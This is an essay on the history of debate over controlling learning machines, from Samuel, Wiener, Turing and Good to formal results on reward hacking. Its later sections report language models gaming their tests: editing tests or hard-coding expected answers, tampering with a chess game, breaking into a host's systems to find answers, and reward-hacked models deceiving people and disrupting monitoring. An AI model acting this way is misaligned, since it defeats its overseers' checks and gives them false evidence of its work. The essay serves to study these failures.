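Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. He distinguished two approaches. In the first, researchers try to understand intellectual processes such as search, planning and induction completely. In the second, they try to duplicate the supposed behaviour of the brain by studying randomly connected networks. His argument about intentions fits the first approach much better. A programmer who has understood a process and written it down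 can reasonably say that the machine is carrying out his ideas, but it is harder to say whose ideas a random network is carrying out once it has learned something.

By 1964 Samuel was prepared to discuss what he considered only an apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it would act independently of them. He guessed that making a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That estimate is nearly a hundred million times too high. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, so at those prices the cells would cost $0.5 billion and the connections $10 billion.

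The exception matters more than the bad sum. An artificial brain would also follow rules at every step, and the formula above applies to a machine of any complexity. If such a machine could act independently of its makers, then following their rules does not guarantee that it stays under their control. So Samuel needed a further premise. He believed that people would become more likely to build an artificial brain only as they understood thinking better, and that their control over it would grow with that understanding. In his view, teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than doing the machine's work oneself.

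This claim about how engineering works could turn out to be false. Samuel's program is mild evidence against it, because the program corrected his signs and later beat him. Neural networks, which descend from the random nets in his 1962 article, are much stronger evidence, because engineers now train them to do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand.

### Samuel's verdict in 1981

In 1981 Samuel wrote comments on an early paper of Wiener's for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. He liked the paper, in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, and contrasted it with the *Science* article. Samuel wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and called it an irony of fate that Wiener did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In the covering letter, Samuel (1981) admitted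 that it was very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

The drafts that survive with the letter are blunter. In one, Samuel says that people who follow Wiener do science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". In another, he returns to a remark from the early paper, that the dangers of the machine are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and says that this conclusion still holds. The remark summarises his view well but is hardly reassuring, because a stupidity built into a fast machine can do a great deal of harm, and Samuel never explained why it couldn't.

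The drafts also weaken Samuel's 1964 defence, which relied on the brain being far too complex to copy. By 1981 he thought that very large scale integration, which puts huge numbers of circuit elements on one chip, had greatly narrowed the gap. He considered the computer a million times faster than the brain and much more reliable, and he expected it to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond it. He guessed that these developments would have made Wiener more anxious, but did not ask whether he should be more anxious himself.

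Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and that no catastrophe had happened. Decades later, *The Original AI Doomer* makes the same point that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. But Wiener's main warning was about learning machines that run too fast for people to interfere with, and the twenty safe years up to 1981 are weak evidence about such machines. By Samuel's own account, computers in 1981 mostly stored and processed information, and the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised.

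### Objections from people who were not afraid

Samuel had left his opponents a choice between magic and the view that people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked on artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, readily accepted the second. Burck reports their position that a human being is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Genes program people at birth, and after that their talents depend on how they absorb and use their experiences. If this is right, people's purposes also derive from earlier causes by fixed rules. We don't usually conclude from this that people have no purposes, so the same kind of origin can't by itself show that a machine has none.

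Samuel would have said that this makes the human will an illusion. Many philosophers would disagree. Compatibilists hold that a person can have a will, and a free one, even if every action has causes that determine it. If they are right, Samuel offered a false choice, because people's actions might be mechanical in his sense without their wills being an illusion.

Newell and Simon also objected to the idea that a program cannot create anything. They proposed that to create is to produce "effective surprise", in the creator as well as in others. They imagined a very large program written independently by different people over a long period. It would take in a rich environment, make each step depend on what it had found, and modify itself in the light of experience. They thought its behaviour would at some point become rich enough to produce effective surprise, and people would then have to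 call it creative or change the definition. Samuel wrote of the intentions of "the human programmer", but this program has no single programmer, and its parts may combine to do something that none of the people who wrote them had in mind.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could point to a small success of their own, the Logic Theory Program, which they had written with J. C. Shaw of the Rand Corporation. In 1956 it began to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. At least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than the one in the book. Every step of that proof followed from axioms Whitehead and Russell had laid down themselves, yet they had missed it.

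None of this made Newell and Simon share Wiener's fears. Burck counts them among the "optimistic extremists", and they looked forward to machines that could solve problems too ill structured for people. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck also interviewed or quoted at length, took nearly the opposite position. He agreed with Samuel that computers have nothing like human motivation, and thought this made them dangerous. If machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer works only on the problem it has been given, while people serve many motives at once, even when they think they are concentrating on one thing. Neisser thought this difference did no harm in technical work, but he expected it to matter a great deal in military, economic or moral decisions, where people can't reduce success to a simple criterion and situations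 arise that the programmer did not anticipate.

Newell and Simon rejected Samuel's premise but were not alarmed, and Neisser was alarmed even though he accepted it. So whether machines have wills seems to tell us much less than Samuel supposed about whether to be alarmed by them.

### Is the danger in people?

A milder version of Samuel's view is that computers can be dangerous, but that the danger comes from the people who use them. The engineer Robert Fano gave a simple form of this argument in 1964, in an article that U.S. News & World Report printed beside its interview with Wiener. He compared a computer to a knife, which is a tool for eating but also a weapon in irresponsible hands. The comparison fits misuse well, but not the case of Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner was neither malicious nor reckless. It also misses that a learning machine, unlike a knife, can work out its own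 way of doing its job.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has since made a much fuller case. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), ends with a line from Wiener's 1950 book, that the machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it". Pinker thinks Wiener was right about this and wrong to be so gloomy about technology. Wiener had explained how a society can steer itself by feedback, through its laws, norms and institutions, and Pinker argues that a society which does this well can also tame its machines. (Wiener's own view had changed by 1960.)

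Pinker makes a modern version of Samuel's argument against the fear that machines will seize power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find "novel means to attain a goal", which is different from wanting something. People want to dominate rivals because natural selection shaped them that way, and a designed machine has no such history. This is more persuasive than Samuel's version because it does not depend on where rules come from or on any theory of the will. But Pinker's definition also supports the first step of Wiener's argument, since a machine that finds novel means to a goal will sometimes find means that its designers did not think of.

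Pinker also discusses machines that do harm by taking a goal literally, such as one that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, and that engineers could not forget to include them.

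This argument fits badly with Pinker's other one. If wanting is separate from intelligence, an intelligent machine need not want what people intended. It might understand that the town's residents would rather not drown and still act only on the water level, because its goal includes nothing else. Pinker needs a reason to think that a machine which understands people's intentions will also act on them, and that reason has to come from how engineers design and train the machine, not from its general intelligence. The scenarios don't need an all-powerful machine either. Samuel's program, which was not brilliant at anything, shuffled its kings about because it followed its goal literally.

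Pinker's argument from testing is better. He says engineers develop AI step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. Samuel's experience supports him, because the aimless king moves appeared in practice games, did no harm and were fixed. Pinker also stressed that the AI of 2019 was narrow, limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is no longer true, but the argument from testing does not depend on it.

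His best evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed their designs and rules. In 1964, Burck had trusted competition to correct mistakes in a similar way. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that people would hand difficult decisions to computers, and that military systems might react too fast for anyone to exercise judgment. Burck replied that the warnings rested on supposition, and that a business that surrendered its judgment to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors.

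Both replies rely on learning from mistakes, which Wiener also recommended. This approach works when the mistakes are small enough to survive and people find out about them soon enough to change course. Car crashes and failing businesses meet those conditions fairly well, but nuclear war, the case that worried Wiener most, does not.

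## The early case for correcting machines while they learn and work

Wiener advised people to get a machine's purpose right before starting it if they could not interfere with it afterwards. Several of his contemporaries gave more thought to how people would interfere. They expected people to routinely teach machines, check their work and overrule them. A bad habit or a poorly stated goal would then matter less, because people would correct it along the way. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, described such a routine twelve years before Wiener and Samuel argued in *Science*.

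### Turing's pupils

In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing used "interference" to mean any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves. It ranged from "screwdriver interference", in which somebody replaces parts of the machine, to "paper interference", in which somebody only gives it information that changes what it does next. Turing thought people received paper interference nearly all the time by talking to one another, so he saw nothing odd in a machine that needed a lot of it.

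One machine in the report learns from two interfering inputs, pleasure and pain. It starts with an incomplete table of instructions. When the table doesn't cover a situation, the machine picks an action at random and enters it tentatively. A pleasure signal makes all the tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal cancels them all. Suppose the machine has made two useful tentative entries and then a third that leads to a blunder. If the teacher signals pain, the machine loses all three. Had the teacher signalled pleasure just before the third entry, the first two would have been permanent, so the timing of an intervention matters as well as its content.

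Turing worked through one such education on paper until, according to the abstract of *Intelligent Machinery*, the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. He found the method a little disappointing because, unlike a schoolteacher with a child, he first had to keep the machine under continuous pain and watch it for thousands of steps to work out which internal situation it was in at any moment.

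Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture, divided the work between two people. A schoolmaster teaches the machine to understand English, mostly while it plays chess, Go and perhaps bridge. He has a pleasure key and a pain key but may not know in detail how the machine works. The mechanic who built it keeps it running and may not teach. If he suspects that it has been operating incorrectly, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. (Samuel later did much the same by hand when his checkers program went astray.)

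Turing separated the roles of teacher and mechanic to guard against cheating. A mechanic who also taught could choose experiences that forced the machine into a form he had planned, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. Because the separation was meant to test the mechanic's good faith, Turing would not have used it at the experimental stage. He did not design it as a safety measure, but it contains the parts of one: one person watches the machine's behaviour, another maintains its mechanism, and the machine can be returned to an earlier state.

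Turing expected the teacher's work to become lighter. The machine would keep a record of its past choices and how they turned out, and would look up similar situations before choosing again. It would also come to treat as desirable whatever had regularly accompanied the pleasure key. It might learn to treat an angry remark from the teacher as so ominous that he no longer needed to "apply the cane". At a very late stage, the machine would take over part of the correcting by investigating for itself how to weigh conflicting experiences, which a crude majority vote had settled at first.

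The lecture also gives a way to estimate how much a few interventions are worth. Turing wanted each machine to have a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in making choices. An experimenter could fake some of those choices, say ten of them. An unaided machine would make the same ten choices by luck with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

so about one unaided machine in a thousand would develop as far as the one with the faked choices. Put the other way round, ten good interventions do about as much as building a thousand machines and keeping the best. Turing warned that this could not be exact, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the assisted machine might have been lucky in its other choices too. The sum also takes for granted that the experimenter knows which ten choices to fake.

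Turing took part in a BBC discussion in January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He said that parents and teachers repeatedly step in to stop a child doing one thing or encourage it to do another, and that machines would need the same. When he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation, it learned so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal before he got any results. Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning, and Turing said he supposed they both had.

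A machine that learns slowly gives its teacher plenty of time, but Turing did not expect machines to stay slow. He thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" once the method had started to work, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He mentioned an off switch in passing in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk first broadcast in May 1951. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He never said how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. Turing argued well that machines need intervention to learn, but he gave hardly any reason to think that intervention would keep a clever machine under control.

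### Good and the docile machine

In 1962, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that it was a cliché to say a computer does only what people program it to do, except when it goes wrong. Samuel had defended a similar view two years earlier. Good thought the cliché had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners but was becoming less convincing, partly because computers now played draughts. In a note, he proposed that a machine has made a judgment if it has made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers do not fully understand. He expected training by reinforcement to produce such decisions.

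Good's plan of education resembled Turing's. People would train a machine as they train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. The hard part would be to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought the step from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, was mostly a matter of money. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop explosively, and he guessed 1978 as the date.

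He gave control much less space. He wrote that the machines would have to be properly "motivated", and he answered the objection that something without feelings can't be motivated. Homing missiles, he pointed out, behave as if they were. Low-grade robots would take their orders from people. Eventually there should be only one great machine, because several might come into conflict. He called this machine an oracle and thought the United Nations should control it.

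These arrangements are weaker than they look. Good put the robots' "brains" in the main machines, so a person who gives a robot orders depends on a system they do not command in the same way. Good also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect into one, which he welcomed as a possible route to world government. But two machines that make that decision themselves are not under anyone's control in the ordinary sense, and he did not explain how the United Nations would come to be in charge of the combined machine.

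In 1965 Good stated the condition more carefully. In a paper on the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine would then advise people on how to supervise it, which could help a great deal, since it may know things about itself that its builders do not. But the advice is worth having only if the machine is already docile. People would need an independent way to check that, and Good's condition doesn't include one.

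### A person between the machine and the world

Johnson and Kobler, whose warnings Burck answered, wanted people to stay involved for as long as machines fell short. Their article, *The Man-Computer Relationship* (1962), responded to Wiener and quoted his warning about the war game. They wanted to set out what people must do to keep his prediction from coming true. Johnson was an electrical engineer and Kobler a clinical and social psychologist, and much of their case concerns the people who use computers.

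They thought that people hand over the very decisions they feel uneasy about. When people cannot define how well they do a job themselves, they want a neat, well-structured answer, and they come to feel that the machine's partial solution is closer to right than their own. The output's "aura of respectability" and the time it saves tempt them to accept it without question. Burck gives their example of a new highway. A computer can plot the route from physical factors as a routine calculation, and people may not notice that the calculation left out whether the road would make the place ugly.

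Johnson and Kobler proposed that researchers continue to study learning machines as "games" with expanding values. But they argued that until people could better determine what they required of machines, automatic decision systems should not act on human systems "without intervening realistic human processing". This rule is more precise than Turing's or Good's because it allows free experimentation and places the human check at the point where a decision begins to affect people.

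J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had proposed a similar division of work for the sake of efficiency. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected a partnership in which people would set the goals, determine the criteria and do the evaluating. He wanted people and computers to control complex situations together without "inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". On this view, keeping a person in the process for safety also makes the system work better, at least while the person can keep up.

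Johnson and Kobler's own observations show how the rule could fail. If people tend to accept whatever a computer prints, a person who has to approve its decisions may approve all of them. If a military system reacts too fast for anyone to judge its decisions, as they feared, approval is a formality even for someone inclined to object. The word "realistic" in their rule presumably excludes such checks, but it doesn't specify how to arrange better ones.

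People also make mistakes. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that the strategist Herman Kahn thought a nuclear war was most likely to start by accident, and that he counted human error among the possible accidents, along with false alarms and mechanical faults. A person added to a system may catch the machine's errors but may also introduce new ones. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on how well the person understands it.

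Some computer specialists complained to Burck that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners were vastly stupid or bent on self-destruction. The complaint seems unfair, since people can defer to a machine because they are busy or because it has been right many times before. Burck conceded that the warnings had a valid point, and said that military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by the machines' speed.

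### Fano's river

Fano thought it was a mistake to talk of stopping computer technology. He directed Project MAC at MIT, which was building a computer system for more than a hundred people to use at once. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in 1964 about halting it before it was too late, he replied, "You can never stop these things." He compared the attempt to trying to keep a river from the sea. People can build dams and waterworks to control the flow, he said, but if they try to stop it, the water will swamp them.

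Fano was talking about a whole technology, and his argument does not carry over to a single machine, because cutting the power to one computer does not make pressure build up behind it. Even for the technology, his comparison to a river does not give a reason. Wiener came closer to giving one in his own interview when he said that people cannot undo the knowledge of how to build computers, so it will always be possible to use them. He did not conclude that people must use them at every opportunity. He said that advances had been restrained before, and that a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately.

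Fano's waterworks analogy is compatible with most of what Johnson and Kobler wanted, since a rule that a person must review certain decisions channels the use of computers without halting it. The main difference is timing. Engineers build a dam before the flood, and Fano had little to offer anyone who finds a particular machine already misbehaving.

### Putting back the machine, but not the world

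The case for correction is strongest between lessons. Turing's mechanic can restore a machine because its earlier state is something he can record and copy. Let $m_t$ be the state of the machine at time $t$, and $w_t$ the state of everything outside it that its actions have affected. Returning the machine to an earlier time $s$ has this effect:

$$(m_t, w_t) \rightarrow (m_s, w_t)$$

The machine goes back and the world stays where it is. During a chess lesson this hardly matters, since $w_t$ is a board that anyone can set up again. If the mechanic restores the state after lesson 180 when the schoolmaster has reached lesson 200, the price is twenty repeated lessons. (He does have to know roughly when the trouble began. A bad habit from lesson 50 will survive the restoration.)

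Once a machine's work has affected the outside world, correcting the machine may not undo those effects. A planner who dislikes the computed route of a highway can change it by running another calculation while the route exists only on paper. Once builders have cleared half the route, restoring the computer to last month's settings will not undo the clearing.

How long people have to correct an action depends on the equipment that carries it out as well as on the machine that decides. According to Hong, when the United States relied on bombers, a president could recall them for two or three hours after giving the order, until they reached the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could recall them after launch. People therefore had to catch a faulty decision before launch, whether it came from a person or a computer.

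Interrupting a machine partway through a task sometimes works well. Hong retells a story that the critic Lewis Mumford liked about the astronaut John Glenn. When the automatic control of Glenn's spacecraft began to malfunction, he insisted on flying it by hand and sent the message "Let man take over!" Intervening made sense because Glenn could do the task himself. If nobody had been able to, switching off the automatic control would have left the spacecraft in orbit with no control.

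People who wait to interrupt a machine until they understand what it is doing may thus be too late to prevent harm. But if they stop it at the first doubt, they may leave a half-finished state that is worse than if the machine had never started. Turing's mention of cutting the power at "strategic moments" suggests that some moments are worse than others, but neither he nor Good pursued the problem. Johnson and Kobler's rule avoids part of it, because rejecting a decision before the machine acts on it leaves nothing half done. The rule helps less with a machine that acts many times a second. Nobody can review each action in advance, so any human check has to interrupt a run already under way.

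## Do learned strategies depart from what people intended?

How often people need to stop or overrule a learning machine depends on how often its strategy departs from their intent. Wiener's evidence for such departures was mostly hypothetical. Researchers have since worked out when an incomplete goal must lead to a bad result. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how often language models reach a goal by means people had ruled out.

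### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Suppose a clinic wants its doctors to be both quick and thorough. Call speed $a$ and thoroughness $b$, and let the intended goal be to maximize $a + b$. The manager tells a scheduling program to maximize only $a$, because speed is easy to measure. The doctors have limited time, so $a + b \le 10$. The program's best strategy is $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, because time spent on thoroughness reduces speed.

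In this simple case the clinic loses nothing, since it values 10 + 0 as much as 5 + 5. It does lose when each further increase in one quantity takes more away from the other. If the limit is $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$, an even split gives about 7.1 of each, or 14.1 in total, but the program still goes to $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, for a total of 10. If the clinic starts at $a = 5$ and $b = 8.7$, its total is 13.7, and the program's first changes raise it to 14.1. The total then falls to 13.4 when $a$ reaches 9, and to 10 at the end. A manager who looked only at the first few weeks would conclude that the stated goal worked well.

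In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved general versions of these results. In their model, people value several features of the world, and a robot's stated goal rises with some of them but omits at least one. Limited resources force trade-offs among all the features, and each has a lowest possible value. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal, so it would not have settled.

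As the first version of the clinic shows, this need not do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to guarantee harm. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. They show that this holds, under some technical assumptions, when each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes. Then, for any bad outcome, a robot that optimises its goal completely will produce one at least as bad, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

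These results concern optimisation carried to its limit, and they assume that the robot can always trade one feature for another. In practice, features don't always compete. If careful examinations saved patients a second visit, for example, the program would keep some thoroughness because it saved time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can do better by intervening at regular intervals, either to switch the robot off or to give it a new goal built from the features that matter most at that moment. This guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes nothing it takes from the omitted features and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The second requirement is close to Wiener's condition for a useful interruption. If the first isn't met and the robot may waste what it takes, people can guarantee no better result than switching it off at once,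 which gains them nothing.

### Goals that cannot mislead

The clinic's manager might still hope to find an incomplete goal that never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how demanding this is. Write $J_{\text{stated}}(\pi)$ for the average score that a strategy $\pi$ earns on the stated goal, and $J_{\text{intent}}(\pi)$ for its average value by the intent. They call the pair of goals *hackable* if there are two strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

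$$J_{\text{stated}}(\pi) < J_{\text{stated}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{intent}}(\pi) > J_{\text{intent}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but makes things worse. If no such pair of strategies exists, the stated goal is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A goal that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms. A goal that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable so long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving out the kitchen can create a tie between two plans but cannot reverse the owner's preference.

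This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every time, scores 1 on the stated goal, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9. To the owner, the first strategy is worth 1 and the second 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally in settings with finitely many situations and actions, where the score depends only on the current situation and action. If the system can use any strategy, including random ones, an unhackable goal must either rank all strategies exactly as the intended goal does or treat them all as equal. If it can choose only from a finite list of strategies, an incomplete but unhackable goal always exists.

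Skalse and colleagues say that the definition behind the theorem is arguably too strict, and that a hackable goal is far from certain to be hacked. A dishwashing robot's goal counts as hackable if some strategy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but a robot is unlikely to find that strategy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes comparing the result with a baseline, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Under this definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses, reward hacking has occurred if optimising a reasonable-looking goal leaves people worse off, by their own measure, than the baseline did. The clinic that went from 13.7 to 10 would count as a case of reward hacking, unlike the one that stayed at 10.

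### The wrong goal, or the wrong lesson from the right one

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI company OpenAI, describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards along the way make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy is best.

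The boat's stated goal was wrong, so this was reward hacking. A system can also go wrong when its stated goal is right, if it learns to pursue something else that coincided with the goal in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The program was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

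A program that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so *CoinRun* (2023) includes a control, a crude baseline that just kept moving and jumping to the right. The trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and the baseline got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the trained program's greater skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the program had learned to seek the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the program ran straight through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

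The two failures need different repairs. OpenAI could have improved the boat's goal by changing how it scored points. In CoinRun, the reward could stay the same, but the training levels had to separate the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of those levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the program to find it anywhere.

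Programs that evolve by random variation and selection supplied many early cases of reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one that was supposed to repair faulty software and was scored by how many tests the repaired software passed. Given a broken sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers blocked these tricks and eventually got working repairs. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection does not show how common such cases are. They do say that the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something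 other than what they intended.

### Language models and the tests they had to pass

The racing program had no general knowledge of what a race was for, so its makers could attribute its behaviour to this lack of knowledge. That explanation is much harder to apply to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can describe what people usually want. Developers then train them further by reinforcement, often on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark.

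In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win at chess against a strong chess program. Models trained to reason at length before acting often tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent. Some older models did so only after the experimenters told them that normal play would not work. The instruction to win did not forbid tampering, and the set-up lacked the built-in constraints that Wiener had proposed as a safeguard in 1950. The result also comes from a single artificial setting.

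*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers a much wider range of work. METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and o3 hacked its score in every run of one task. METR suggests that the research tasks may have been harder, or that letting the model see all the scoring code may have made hacking easier to think of. These rates may be too low, because each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

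People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. After o3 had produced one plan for hacking its score, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. Answers given afterwards don't reveal what caused the plan, but they do show that o3 could distinguish what the user intended from what would raise its score, which the racing program could not.

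METR also tried asking o3 not to hack its score on a task where it did so in 80 per cent of runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR asked o3 not to cheat, and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The lowest rate was 70 per cent, both when METR asked o3 not to reward hack and when METR gave it a story in which the work would help Alzheimer's research. METR ran each version only 20 times, so these differences could be chance, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the behaviour.

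A few months later, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provided the cleanest experiment. It took programming tasks from two standard collections and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions implied 2. The researchers told the models to put the instructions first and not to change the tests. Any program that passed must therefore have broken the instructions. On the larger software tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the known correct solution or the unchanged program could pass.

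OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the larger tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests despite the ban. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. The result is convincing because Zhong and colleagues knew in advance that no legitimate solution existed, so they did not have to judge motives.

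### What training contributes

None of these evaluations rewarded the models for a high score. METR's explanation is that the models had learned to exploit scoring systems during earlier training and kept doing so in the evaluations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing models before and after reinforcement training.

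The researchers built eight settings, several of them very different from programming. In one, a model must record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and it can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. An assistant might ignore that message merely because it looks like advertising, so they also tested a version about replacing a different product and counted only the difference between the rates at which the assistant ignored the two messages.

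All four of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could compare exploited the settings more often after reinforcement training, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent elsewhere, which fits the heavy use of programming tasks in training. Part of the increase may simply come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

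Rogero cites more direct evidence from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers gave o3 beliefs about what its users wanted and what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured what the program would reward.

According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 on a study of reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its commercial models. A model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though the training wasn't meant to teach any of this. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. So a flaw in a few programming tests can affect how a model behaves in quite different work, and developers who check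 only its conversations may not notice.

Misgeneralization can look much like reward hacking from outside. Rogero describes programs that learned to recognise pneumonia on chest scans partly by identifying which hospital had taken them, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The programs did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but it fits Langosco and colleagues' account of misgeneralization better, because the stated goal was right and the programs learned a substitute for it that failed in new conditions.

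### Results from 2026

The problem continued in stronger models, though at very uneven rates. Rogero reports that METR found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack its score in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. In June the software company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their test.

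That summer the British government's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them tried to cheat, according to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*. When people asked them about it, they often admitted what they had done, but more than half the time they didn't describe it as wrong.

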